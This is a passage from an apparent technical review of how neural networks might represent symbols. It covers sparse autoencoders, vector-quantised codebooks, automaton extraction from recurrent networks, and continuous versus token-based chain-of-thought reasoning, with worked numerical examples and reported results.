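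The markers kept some trace of the particular words, so they were not perfectly abstract. Yang and colleagues think this might help explain why language models, like people, reason better about some subjects than others. It also fits the view that networks only approximate symbols.

DISCOVER's account of stored structures complements Yang and colleagues' account of processing steps. Neither study tested whether heads like these read and write tensor products, and choosing between two patterns is a much simpler problem than rearranging a sentence.

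### Varied data and new combinations

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch on the ABA and ABB patterns. To measure whether a network had an abstract code for the pattern, they averaged its activations at the third word for each pattern, then added the difference between the two averages to its activations for new words. The flip rate is how often this made the network give the other pattern's answer.

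The flip rate depended heavily on the variety of the training data. It was near 0% with 200 training examples and 100% with 100,000. When the networks trained on only two patterns, the rate was 5% with a vocabulary of 100 tokens and close to 100% with 500 or more. Training on ten patterns raised the rate for the 100-token vocabulary to 95%. In some cases the networks first solved the problems another way and developed the abstract code only after much more training.

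The network's design mattered much less. The flip rate was still about 90% or higher after the researchers removed various features of the Transformer, and it was 100% in a plain network without attention. That network took about twice as many training steps to learn the task.

These networks didn't reproduce the whole mechanism in Llama3-70B. The Transformers had symbol abstraction heads, but then selected the answer by rotating their vectors instead of using the other two kinds of head. A high flip rate is also modest evidence of symbols. It shows that a network encodes which of two patterns applies, separately from the words. Harnad would probably not count this as a symbol system, because a single marker with two values has no parts to recombine.

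Li and Webb's experiment helps with a puzzle that McCoy and colleagues raise about their own results. If networks combine roles and fillers systematically, they should easily handle familiar words in new roles, but they often don't. In 2020, Kim and Linzen found that networks trained on "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object. DISCOVER's success with unseen pairs doesn't contradict this, because the networks had already trained on those pairs, which were new only to the formula. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network might learn an orderly code for the combinations in its training data but have no way to extend it to others.

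Li and Webb created a similar situation by letting some tokens appear only as A and others only as B during training, then swapping their roles in the test. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, networks trained only on these restricted tokens failed the test, although they did well on problems like those in training. Networks trained the same way with much larger vocabularies passed.

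## Rewriting activations as sums of dictionary features

DISCOVER needs someone to choose the fillers and roles in advance, which is practical for lists of letters and short sentences but not for everything a language model might process. A sparse autoencoder learns a vocabulary of vectors from millions of activations on ordinary text, then rewrites each activation as a weighted sum of a few of those vectors. This vocabulary is much broader than DISCOVER's, but the result is a list of items without roles.

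### Fitting two concepts into one number

The method assumes superposition, in which a layer represents more concepts than it has dimensions. This can work if few concepts are present at once. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two concepts and one number. Suppose the number is 1 for a text in French, −1 for a text that mentions a dog, and 0 if neither applies. If we read positive numbers as "French" and negative ones as "dog", we are wrong only when a French text mentions a dog, because the two values cancel to 0. If each concept independently occurs in 1% of texts, that happens once in 10,000 texts, and our readings explain about 99% of the variance in each concept.

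We have to treat positive and negative numbers differently to get this result. A decoder that only multiplies the number by a weight and adds a constant explains 50% of the variance, no matter how rare the concepts are. This is why sparse autoencoders set low scores to zero.

### Encoder, sparsity rule and decoder

The encoder turns an activation *x* into a list of strengths *f*, one for each entry in the dictionary. The decoder uses those strengths to build a copy, x̂:

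*f* = σ(*W*<sub>enc</sub>*x* + *b*<sub>enc</sub>)

x̂ = *W*<sub>dec</sub>*f* + *b*<sub>dec</sub>

Each column of *W*<sub>dec</sub> is a dictionary vector. A feature is one dictionary entry, and it is on when its strength is above zero.

The function σ is the sparsity rule. TopK keeps the *k* highest scores and sets the others to zero. JumpReLU gives each feature its own learned threshold and zeroes any score below it. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, used JumpReLU for a large public set of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 3 models. In its basic form, training minimises

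‖*x* − x̂‖² + λ × (number of features on)

where λ sets the price of each extra feature.

Here is an invented dictionary of three features for activations that each consist of two numbers. For simplicity, the encoder uses the dictionary vectors themselves, there are no constants *b*, and every threshold is 0.5.

| Feature | Dictionary vector | Score for [2.0, 0.3] | Score for [1.4, 0.8] |
|---|---|---|---|
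| dog | [1, 0] | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| French | [−0.6, 0.8] | −0.96 | −0.20 |
| question | [−0.6, −0.8] | −1.44 | −1.48 |

For the activation [2.0, 0.3], only "dog" is on, at a strength of 2.0. The copy is [2.0, 0], so the squared error is 0.09. The activation [1.4, 0.8] is exactly 2 times "dog" plus 1 times "French", but the encoder turns on only "dog", at 1.4, because the two vectors overlap and each lowers the other's score. With thousands of dimensions, the overlaps can be much smaller, but many more features can interfere. Gemma Scope 2's dictionaries have between about 16,000 and a million features. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) lists targets of 10–20 active features per token for the sparsest versions and 60–150 for the densest.

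### The discrete part and the continuous part

The set of active features is discrete. Each feature has an arbitrary entry number, so one could write the set as a string of tokens. But a list of feature names leaves out their strengths, which are continuous and which the decoder also uses. Specifying which 50 of 16,384 features are active takes about 486 bits, and storing their strengths at 16 bits each takes another 800.

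Another language model usually names each feature by reading the texts on which it is strongest and writing a short description. The autoencoder's decoder does not use these descriptions, so they are an outside reader's interpretation, which Harnad thought could not ground a symbol.

The set of features also has no structure of its own. Like a plain sum of word vectors, it doesn't record who is chasing whom unless the dictionary has a separate feature for each word in each role. This is why roles and fillers are an alternative choice of unit.

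### How much the copies lose

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) reports both kinds of score for dictionaries of different sizes. The last two columns give the share of prediction loss recovered, with either zeros or the average vector as the uninformative baseline.

| Model and dictionary size | Features on | Squared error | Baseline: zeros | Baseline: average |
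|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 768 | 35 | 2.72 | 91.5% | 87.6% |
| GPT-2, 6,144 | 44 | 1.63 | 96.5% | 94.9% |
| GPT-2, 98,304 | 44 | 1.14 | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B, 16,384 | 43 | 1.72 | 98.3% | 98.0% |

These percentages make the copies look better than they are, as such scores usually do. If uninformative vectors raised the loss from 3 to 10, copies that scored 98.3% would still raise it by 0.12.

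Scores can be higher when more features are on. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports 98.2–99.7% for Gemma 2 2B with dictionaries of 16,000 features, but between 977 and 1,987 of them were on at a time. That model's vectors have only 2,304 numbers, so the supposedly sparse description is hardly shorter than the vector.

Variance explained can overstate reconstruction quality even more. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained autoencoders on a middle layer of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B and explained 99.96% of the variance. A few enormous values in this model put nearly all the variance along a single direction, which is easy to reconstruct. The other directions together account for only about 0.11% of the variance, and the autoencoders missed a third of that. Across the models they tested, reconstructions with 64 active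 features missed 12–33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. The effect is smaller in Gemma Scope 2, where excluding that direction roughly doubles the unexplained share.

In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared sparse autoencoders with 80 and 160 active features on Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The extra features made little difference to variance explained but generally reduced the damage to the model's predictions. The damage was greatest in layers 2–4, both when the autoencoders copied the full activations and when they copied the feed-forward outputs.

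A part of a vector that holds little of its variance can strongly affect a model's answers. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment at Anthropic that split the vector for a concept into two parts. One part, which held only 6–7% of the variance, was a combination of a few directions that each make the model more likely to produce a particular word. When the researchers swapped this part for another concept's, the new concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder.

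### Dark matter and the limits of size

The error in an autoencoder's reconstruction of an activation might be random noise, concepts the dictionary hasn't learned yet, or something this kind of dictionary can't learn. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, showed that much of the error was not random. They fitted a linear map from each activation to its error. On new activations, the map explained 15–72% of the variance in the error, depending on the autoencoder. Predictions of the error's size alone explained 70–95% of the variance in size.

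They then separated the error into the part that the linear map predicted and the remainder. In the middle layers, larger dictionaries reduced the predictable part, as would be expected if it contained concepts that didn't fit in a small dictionary. The remainder stayed about the same size when the number of active features was held fixed. New autoencoders trained on the remainder also did worse and found less interpretable features. Both parts raised the model's prediction loss roughly in proportion to their size.

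For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues fitted a curve to the unexplained variance for a dictionary of *n* features:

unexplained = 0.186 + 2.708 × *n*<sup>−0.317</sup>

By this formula, 16,384 features leave 31% unexplained and a million leave 22%. An infinite dictionary would still leave almost 19%, though that figure is an extrapolation.

Some features in a larger dictionary capture information that a smaller one misses. Leask and colleagues added features one at a time from a dictionary of 1,536 features to one of 768, and checked whether the reconstructed activations became more accurate. Features unlike any in the smaller dictionary tended to help. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and the smaller dictionary's reconstructions were noticeably worse on texts where that feature was active. Adding features similar to existing ones tended to make the reconstructions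 worse, because the combined dictionary counted the same information twice.

Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, link the error that larger dictionaries can't remove to the shape of the data. They fitted scaling curves to 844 autoencoders covering every layer of two Gemma 2 models, and found that the geometry of a layer's activations predicted how much a wider dictionary helped. In a controlled test on 150 artificial surfaces, the number of dimensions of the surface governed how quickly the error fell, while its curvature governed how much remained at the largest dictionary size. A sum of a few straight directions can only approximate a curve, so curvature is a plausible source of the remaining error in language models, though the controlled evidence comes from artificial data.

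### Einstein, blue squares and words beginning with S

For features to work as symbols, we would want a stable vocabulary, but the vocabulary changes with the size of the dictionary. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic found a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text. In a larger dictionary it split into three features, one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded text.

This is a problem because larger dictionaries merge concepts as well as drawing finer distinctions, as Leask and colleagues found. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six features, one for each colour and each shape, needs two to describe a blue square, while a dictionary of nine can have a feature for each combination and use only one. Since training penalises each active feature, it favours the nine combinations over the six basic concepts.

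To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 dictionary vectors of the first. It had 2,304 features and used about four for each vector. It split the vector for "Albert Einstein" into features for scientists, famous people, Germany, space, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right original feature from five options 73% of the time. However, the second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the vectors, so the parts were far from a complete definition. The experiment also doesn't show that the model being studied builds its representation of Einstein from these parts.

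Splitting can happen even when the data has no finer structure. Shi and colleagues describe a test in which Makelov and colleagues used artificial data with exactly two clusters. A dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed features scored better on the training objective than the best dictionary of two features.

In a related fault called absorption, a feature is off for some inputs that fit its label. Because the word "short" always begins with S, an autoencoder can add the "begins with S" direction to the vector for "short" and turn on one feature instead of two. Chanin and colleagues found a case of this in Gemma 2 2B, where a feature for words beginning with S was off for "short" while a feature for the word itself was on. Switching off the "short" feature greatly reduced the model's preference for the right first letter, and every other feature had less than a tenth of that effect. The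 information was therefore still in the code, but a rule based only on which features were on would classify "short" as not beginning with S. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives the reverse case, in which "labrador" is never on without "dog", and an optimal dictionary with a "dog" feature must mix the labrador direction into that feature.

### Different runs, different dictionaries

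Training the same autoencoder twice from different random starting points doesn't produce the same dictionary. Researchers usually count a feature as shared if its vector has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with a vector from the other run. By that measure, Leask and colleagues found 94% agreement between two small GPT-2 dictionaries, but Paulo and Belrose found only about 30% for Llama-3-8B.

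Delisle and Tan found that in five models, the features that seemed most important were the least likely to have a match in another run. They ranked features by how much the prediction loss rose when they switched each one off. On average, 47 of GPT-2's top 50 features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random.

They traced this to the single direction that dominates the variance. Suppose an autoencoder has to reproduce [10, 0]. It can use one feature, [1, 0], at a strength of 10, or two features, [0.8, 0.6] and [0.8, −0.6], at 6.25 each, because their second coordinates cancel. TopK limits only the number of active features, so it doesn't favor either solution, and different runs settle on different ones. Switching off one feature of the pair leaves the other's second coordinate uncancelled, which damages the model and makes the missing feature look important.

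Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and added it back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, agreement between runs on the top 50 features rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%, and the reconstructions also improved. Agreement across the whole dictionary stayed between 44% and 68%, so a large part of the dictionary still depended on the run.

This instability may matter less than it seems, because Gerasimov and colleagues, whose work Shi and colleagues review, found that the unstable features had weak effects and mostly responded to rare details of wording. These features also occupied much the same subspace in every run, as if the runs differed only in the axes used to describe it. This is good support for the claim that autoencoders find real structure, but weaker support for treating each feature as a word in a fixed language.

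### Are weekdays a circle or seven points?

A dictionary feature is a single direction, but some concepts seem to need at least two. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find circular representations of the days of the week and months of the year in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. Intervening on circular representations in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B affected the models' answers to questions such as which day comes two days after Monday.

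Two numbers can locate a day of the week on a circle, but a sparse autoencoder tends to use separate features for different stretches of the circle. The labels "Monday" and "Tuesday" then don't show that the days are neighbours. Bhalla and colleagues (2026) tested five designs on Llama-3.1-8B and found that curved concepts took up many more features than they had dimensions. Most of the dictionaries represented calendar years with some features for the decade and others for the final digit.

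If a model used every point on such a curve, no finite set of symbols could capture it exactly. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested whether the weekday circle is continuous in this sense. The researchers moved the activation at the weekday's name around the circle in equal steps at an early layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The model's behaviour changed little near each of the seven days and quickly between them.

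Gupta and colleagues also looked for something the gaps might represent. One candidate was the time of day, with Monday evening lying partway to Tuesday, but moving halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while a step of the same size off the circle changed it by one to two hours. Another was uncertainty, but sentences like "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" moved the activation towards the centre of the circle, not round to the other day. In ordinary web text, after subtracting the effect of the preceding words, they found that the activations formed seven clusters.

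This is encouraging for converting representations of weekdays into symbols. One of seven tokens would capture the day, though the distance from the centre would still carry a continuous measure of confidence. Gupta and colleagues point out that weekdays are already a discrete concept, and leave colour and other continuous concepts for future work. Shi and colleagues also cite a study of a counting task in which a model appears to manipulate positions along a curve.

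### Labels written from the strongest examples

A label based on the texts where a feature is strongest may not fit the texts where it is weaker. Bolukbasi and colleagues demonstrated this problem in 2021, before sparse autoencoders became popular for language models. They asked people to describe what the sentences scoring highest on a single coordinate of BERT's vectors had in common. For one coordinate, people gave three confident but incompatible descriptions, one for each of three collections of text. Each description fitted the highest-scoring sentences in its collection, but at most one could be right about the coordinate's whole range.

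People found patterns in 82% of the sets of top sentences for random directions, compared with 80% for the real coordinates and 14% for sentences chosen at random. Nearby vectors tend to belong to similar sentences, so the top sentences for almost any direction will have something in common.

A stricter test gives a language model the label and asks it to predict where the feature will be active, including for weak examples. Engels and colleagues did this in ten bands of activation strength. Even tests of this kind can be too easy. Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders with the dictionary vectors or the encoder frozen at random values, or with the vectors kept close to their random starting points. These versions scored 0.87 on a labelling test, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. In another experiment, on artificial data built from 3,200 known directions, two autoencoder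 designs explained about 67% of the variance but closely matched only three of the directions.

Defenders can point to tests that random dictionaries fail. When researchers tried to control a model's answers by editing a few features, frozen random dictionaries worked markedly worse than trained ones. Features from a model trained on chess moves reconstructed the board position with a score of 0.85, compared with 0.01 for features from an untrained network and 0.98 for simple classifiers trained on the chess model's activations. The features therefore contain information about what the model represents, but a convincing label is weak evidence that a particular feature is one of the model's own units.

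### Newer designs

Several newer autoencoders address particular faults. Matryoshka autoencoders contain a series of nested dictionaries. Each dictionary has to reproduce the activation using only the features it contains, which discourages broad features from staying inactive when a narrower one could replace them. In one benchmark, widening the dictionary from about 4,000 to 65,000 features made absorption worse in every design except Matryoshka. Gemma Scope 2 uses Matryoshka training, and *Tree SAE* (2026) describes another design that learns a hierarchy of features. Shi and colleagues caution that nesting imposes a hierarchy in advance and doesn't show that the model uses one.

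McDougall and colleagues also briefly trained some autoencoders further, penalising changes to the model's predictions as well as reconstruction errors. This should help the autoencoders capture directions that have little variance but a large effect on the model's behaviour.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describe giving the autoencoder the average activation over a whole turn of a conversation instead of the activation at one token. In one test, a model had wrongly answered that 95 was the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The strongest features from the ordinary, single-token autoencoder concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest turn-averaged feature concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. A language model judge preferred the turn-averaged features as a description of the turn 77% of the time. But when it used the features to pick the right turn from ten,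 it succeeded 74% of the time with the turn-averaged features and 95% with the ordinary ones.

Leask and colleagues doubt that a dictionary of any size will yield a unique and complete list of basic units. They recommend trying several sizes and keeping the one that works best for the task.

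## Forcing a network's state into a finite set of codes

A sparse autoencoder's description of an activation still contains continuous numbers, because the decoder uses the strength of each feature. Vector quantisation removes these numbers by replacing a vector with the nearest entry in a fixed list, so the entry's position in the list is enough to rebuild the replacement exactly. Researchers can apply it to a trained network from outside, or build it into the network so that later layers receive only vectors from the list.

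### Choosing the nearest code

The list is a codebook, and each vector in it is a code. Here is an invented codebook of three codes, with the distance from each code to two activations:

| Code | Vector | Distance from [1.4, 0.8] | Distance from [0.9, 1.1] |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [2, 0] | 1.00 | 1.56 |
| 2 | [0, 2] | 1.84 | 1.27 |
| 3 | [−1, −1] | 3.00 | 2.83 |

The activation [1.4, 0.8] gets code 1, so the next layer receives [2, 0]. The activation [0.9, 1.1] gets code 2 and becomes [0, 2]. The two activations were 0.58 apart, but their replacements are 2.83 apart. The activation [5, −3] also gets code 1, although it is more than 5 away from [1.4, 0.8].

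These jumps make training difficult. Training relies on gradients, which measure how a tiny change in each number would affect the loss. If 1.4 becomes 1.41, the code is still 1 and the output is still [2, 0], so the gradient is zero. Lorello and Lippi (2023), in *The Challenge of Learning Symbolic Representations*, point out that the gradient of any such step function is zero everywhere except at the jumps, where it is undefined. So the layers before the codebook get no signal to learn from.

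The usual way round this is the straight-through estimator, which calculates gradients as if the codebook returned its input unchanged. Suppose the gradient at [2, 0] is [0.5, −0.2], meaning that the loss would fall if the first number were a little smaller and the second a little larger. The estimator assigns the same gradient to the original activation. A step of size 1 against it would move [1.4, 0.8] to [0.9, 1.0], which is closer to code 2. The next layer would then receive [0, 2] instead of [2, 0]. The gradient only predicts the effect of small changes, and this one is much larger, so the loss might rise. Lorello and Lippi warn that the estimator can misdirect training when the step function greatly changes its input.

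It therefore helps to keep activations and codes close together. *TopoEvo* (2026), which uses vector quantisation to diagnose faults in software, gives a common formula for this part of the loss:

‖sg(*z*) − *c*‖² + β‖*z* − sg(*c*)‖²

Here *z* is the activation, *c* is its nearest code, and sg marks a vector that the program treats as fixed. The first term pulls the code towards the activation, and the second pulls the activation towards the code with a strength set by β.

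Training can still go wrong if nearly all the activations map to a few codes and the other codes go unused, which is called codebook collapse. *Recent Advances in Discrete Speech Tokens* (2025) describes finite scalar quantisation, which avoids this problem by having no codebook. It rounds each number in the vector to one of a few levels, so two numbers with five levels each give 25 possible results.

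### A language model that runs on codes

Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, put codebooks inside language models. The largest model had 410 million parameters and 24 layers, with 16 attention heads per layer. Each head had its own codebook of 10,000 codes, and the model replaced the head's output with the unweighted sum of the eight codes most similar to it. The researchers trained the whole model further on Wikipedia articles so that it could adapt to this change.

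Choosing eight codes from 10,000 takes 91 bits, so the 16 attention heads in a layer together transmit 1,456 bits. The corresponding vector for all 16 heads has 1,024 numbers at 16 bits each, or 16,384 bits, about eleven times as many. Tamkin and colleagues compare that whole vector with the 91 bits from a single head, which overstates the reduction. Elevenfold is still a severe reduction, and because attention is the only route between positions, all information about earlier words that reached a position had to pass through these codes. The vector running through the layers stayed continuous, as did the feed-forward outputs added to it.

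The model predicted the next token correctly 46.7% of the time, about as good as an ordinary model with 160 million parameters. With 64 codes per head, accuracy was 48.4%. The same model trained further without codebooks was correct 50.5% of the time.

These figures depend on retraining the model. When the researchers froze it and trained only the codebooks, accuracy fell to 31%, and to 28% if the codebooks learned only to reconstruct the activations. The experiment therefore shows that a network can learn to work with discrete codes, but not that codes can replace the vectors of a network trained without them.

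The codes gave the researchers some control over the topic of the model's texts. They looked for codes that were active on more than half the tokens of some text, and picked by hand the ones that seemed to track a topic. The model mentioned football in 7.5% of its texts without intervention, and in 95% when they replaced all eight codes with copies of a football code in eight of its 384 heads. The model often introduced the topic only after several words, where it fitted the context.

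In a smaller experiment where the right answers were known, Tamkin and colleagues trained a four-layer network on sequences from an artificial machine with 100 states, each written as two digits and followed by one of ten others. Some codes in the feed-forward layers responded to particular states with an average precision of 97.1%, compared with 70.5% for the best single units. Swapping one state's codes for another's shifted the network's predictions almost entirely to those for the new state. However, this version allowed only one code at a time in each head and feed-forward layer, and only 64% of the moves between states it generated were legal, compared with 97% without codebooks. In later layers, states that shared a code tended to have similar successors, so those codes kept some information useful for the next prediction but did not identify the machine's current state.

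*Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) looked for codes across the layers of a language model. In one set of film reviews, "entertainment" got one code in a negative review and a different one in a positive review, so the codes reflected context as well as the word. But on average, only 60–76% of the tokens assigned to a code came from texts with the same label, compared with the 50% or 25% expected by chance, depending on the dataset.

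### A picture that carries more than it shows

A code can look meaningful to us while the network relies on other information in it. *Pixel Auto-Encoder* (Furuichi and Tan, 2026) converted activations from the middle of a small language model, LFM3-1.7B, into pictures of 32 × 32 pixels in 32 colours. Each picture holds 5,120 bits, with 5 bits for each of its 1,024 pixels. A decoder turned each picture back into an activation, and the model continued from there.

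Training the system only to reconstruct activations produced pictures that looked like noise, but it raised the model's perplexity only slightly, from 19.5 to 20.8. (Perplexity measures uncertainty. A model choosing evenly among 20 tokens would have a perplexity of 20.) Training the system to also make the pictures resemble 1,613 simple drawings of things such as a ram or a cup raised perplexity to 26.2. Further training of the later layers reduced it to 24.5.

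Identifying one drawing out of 1,613 takes less than 11 bits, which leaves plenty of room for other information. To test whether the model used that room, Furuichi and Tan randomly recoloured 1% of the pixels, or about ten per picture, at the positions where the pictures looked most like the drawings. The pictures looked almost the same, and their similarity to the drawings fell only from 0.898 to 0.880, but perplexity at those positions rose from 41 to 84. With 5% of the pixels changed, it reached 727.

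Some of this damage may come from a decoder that handles unfamiliar noise badly, though Furuichi and Tan say the mechanism is unclear. The drawing also had some influence. After "My favorite animal is the", replacing the drawing with one of a cat made "cats" the most likely next word. In 72 such replacements, the word for the new concept ranked first 14 times and in the top ten 37 times. Still, a person who read only the drawings would miss much of what affected the model's predictions.

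### Turning a recurrent network into an automaton

Researchers were already looking for discrete states in networks in the early 1990s. They worked with recurrent networks, which read a string one symbol at a time and update a single state vector after each one. A finite automaton does the same with a limited number of separate states. This one accepts any string of 0s and 1s that never has three 0s in a row:

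| State | What has happened | After a 0 | After a 1 | Accept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The string is empty or ends in 1 | B | A | Yes |
| B | It ends in one 0 | C | A | Yes |
| C | It ends in two 0s | D | A | Yes |
| D | It has contained 000 | D | D | No |

A recurrent network that has learned this rule may have slightly different vectors after reading "1" and "0101", although both vectors belong to state A. Extracting the automaton requires deciding which vectors count as the same state.

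*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) describes the older methods. Omlin and Giles cut the range of each number in the network's state vector into equal intervals, dividing the space of vectors into boxes. Starting from the network's initial vector, their program fed in each symbol, noted which box the new vector fell in, and repeated this from every new box. With two intervals per number, a state of eight numbers gives 256 boxes, but one of 50 numbers gives 2<sup>50</sup>, or about a million billion. Other researchers grouped the vectors into clusters. They had to choose the number of clusters in advance, and with too few, B and C might fall into the same cluster.

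Weiss and colleagues used L\*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987, which learns an automaton through queries. A query can test whether the network accepts a particular string. The network accepts both "0" and "00", but these strings must lead to different states, because adding another 0 to each produces "00", which the network accepts, and "000", which it rejects.

Once the answers to its queries are consistent, L\* proposes an automaton, which should match the network on every string. Nobody can check every string, so Weiss and colleagues compared the proposal with a second automaton, built by dividing the network's state space into regions. At first the whole space is one region. When the two automata disagree about a string, the program runs the network on it. If the proposal was wrong, L\* gets the string as a counterexample, and if the division was too coarse, the program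 splits a region.

This method recovered the right automaton in under two seconds for each of seven standard test languages, including the one above. On networks trained on random automata with ten states, it found small, accurate automata within 30 seconds. The equal-interval method hadn't finished after 1,000 seconds and had often produced more than 60,000 states.

The method also found mistakes that ordinary tests had missed. One network trained to recognise simple email addresses was right on all 40,000 training examples and all 2,000 test examples, but L\* quickly found that it wrongly accepted "25.net". The program never found a good automaton for this network, and the 134-state automaton it proposed did little better than chance on the training examples. The network had apparently learned something too complicated for a small automaton to capture.

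Finite automata cannot recognize some languages. Checking that brackets balance, for example, requires counting how many are open, and that number has no limit. Wiles, Blair and Bodén discuss recurrent networks that learn to predict such languages in *Representation Beyond Finite States*. When Weiss and colleagues used L\* to extract automata from networks trained on brackets, each counterexample led to an automaton that handled one more level of nesting, and the last one handled eight levels.

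### Kolen's objection

Kolen (1993) argued in *Fool's Gold* that the finite states extracted from a network can be an illusion. The observer makes discrete measurements of a continuous system, and tiny differences between the system's states can grow until they change its behaviour.

A simple invented system shows how this can happen. Its state is a number between 0 and 1, and each step doubles the number and drops anything before the decimal point. Starting from 0.2, it goes to 0.4, 0.8, 0.6 and back to 0.2. Suppose we extract an automaton as Omlin and Giles did, using the first number we find in each region to decide where that region leads.

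If we divide the range into halves, 0.2 leads to 0.4, which is also in the lower half, so we conclude that the system stays in one state. If we divide the range into quarters, we find a cycle of four states. But a system that starts at 0.21 goes to 0.42, 0.84, 0.68 and 0.36, so on the fourth step it is in the second quarter instead of the first. The cycle came from our choice of regions and starting point. *Apparent Computational Complexity in Physical Systems* makes the similar but more general point that changing how finely we observe a system can change how many states it seems to have, and even which class of machine it seems to belong to.

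Weiss and colleagues' method answers part of this objection. Each state in their final automaton exists because the network treated particular strings differently. Two observers who start with different regions should still agree that "0" and "00" lead to different states, since they can add a 0 to each and see what the network does. But agreement between the proposal and the second automaton doesn't prove that either matches the network on all strings. Kolen's objection also still applies to claims about what the states are inside the network, because the automaton describes only which strings the network accepts. Two networks that accept the same strings would have the same smallest automaton even if their vectors were organised quite differently.

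Another approach is to have the network divide its own states. In 1993 Das and Mozer described a recurrent network that grouped its state vectors into discrete states during training, on the assumption that each vector was a true discrete state plus noise. In a network like this, or one with codebooks, the boundaries between states determine what the network computes next, so they aren't an observer's choice. But because the designers chose to make the states discrete, finding discrete states in such a network is not evidence that an ordinary network has them.

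### Reasoning in words or in vectors

Ordinary language models already pass through a discrete code when they reason in writing. At each step the model turns its final vector into one token, and that token's embedding is the next input. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) tested Coconut, a method that skips the token and feeds the final vector straight back in as the next input. They trained GPT-2 on written solutions, replacing the written steps with vectors a few at a time.

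They compared it with the same model reasoning in words, answering immediately, or going through Coconut's training with a meaningless "pause" token in place of each vector:

| Task | Words | Vectors | Pause tokens | No reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8k (school arithmetic problems) | 42.9% | 34.1% | 24.1% | 16.5% |
| ProntoQA (simple logic) | 98.8% | 99.8% | 100.0% | 93.8% |
| ProsQA (logic with many dead ends) | 77.5% | 97.0% | 96.6% | 76.7% |

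A ProsQA problem gives a set of interlinked statements, such as "Every grimpus is a rorpus", and the model must find a chain of them leading to the right conclusion. A model that writes out its steps has to commit to one branch at a time. Hao and colleagues think a vector can hold several branches at once. When they made the model switch to words after one vector, it spread its probability over several possible next steps, and after two vectors it had usually narrowed them down.

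The pause-token results weaken this explanation of the scores. Pause tokens carry no information from one step to the next, yet they did almost as well as vectors on ProsQA. Most of the gain there seems to come from the gradual training, or from not having to write out the steps. On arithmetic, vectors beat pause tokens by ten percentage points, so the vectors' content probably helped, but words did better than both.

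Zou, Xiong and Liu (2026), in *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought*, explain the advantage of words in arithmetic by the way that choosing a token removes small errors. If the vector for "7" is slightly off but "7" is still the most likely token, the next step starts from the exact embedding of "7". A vector that goes straight back in takes its error with it. If each step adds random error of the same average size and multiplies existing differences by *L*, the expected squared error after *M* steps is

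(1 − *L*<sup>2*M*</sup>) / (1 − *L*²) × (squared error added per step)

With *L* = 1.1, the total after 20 steps is about 211 times the error from one step. With *L* = 0.9, the total levels off at about five times that error, so continuous reasoning doesn't necessarily fail. Tokens don't protect against an error large enough to change which token is chosen, because every later step then builds on the wrong token. In a real model, choosing a token also doesn't remove all the earlier error, since later positions can still attend to the earlier vectors.

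Xu and Sato (2025), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, proved that each approach has an advantage on certain problems. Vectors can handle many parts of a problem at once. Adding 64 numbers in pairs takes 63 additions, which a model writing one result at a time must do in sequence, but a sufficiently large vector could hold all the results at each level and finish in six rounds. In their tests on arithmetic expressions, a network that fed all its vectors back in got 99.4% right after four rounds, while one that wrote tokens got 82.5% after 64 steps. (A round takes more calculation than a step, because it updates every position.)

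Models that reason in tokens are better than continuous models at estimating how many solutions a problem has, if a standard conjecture about randomised algorithms is true. They can choose tokens at random to try many possible solutions and measure how often those solutions work. This advantage comes more from randomness than from discreteness. Xu and Sato's continuous models had no random steps in their reasoning, and adding some might remove the difference.

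Continuous reasoning has done much worse on problems with longer solutions. Yerram, He and Choi (2026), in *Training Continuous Chain of Thought Models*, tested several methods on models with 1–1.5 billion parameters. When the written solutions were bare calculations of about 25 tokens, Llama-3.2-1B scored 61.9% when reasoning in words and up to 54.0% when reasoning in vectors. On MATH, where the problems are harder and the solutions are several hundred tokens long, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 52.8% with words and 12–15% with vectors.

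The mistakes of one of these methods, C-MTP, are easier to examine because it builds each vector by averaging the embeddings of a few predicted tokens. The model usually predicted the right words but got the mathematics wrong, dropping signs and digits or producing malformed expressions. Averaging may cause some of these errors because it loses the order of the tokens. Averaging more tokens did much less harm on commonsense questions than on mathematical ones.

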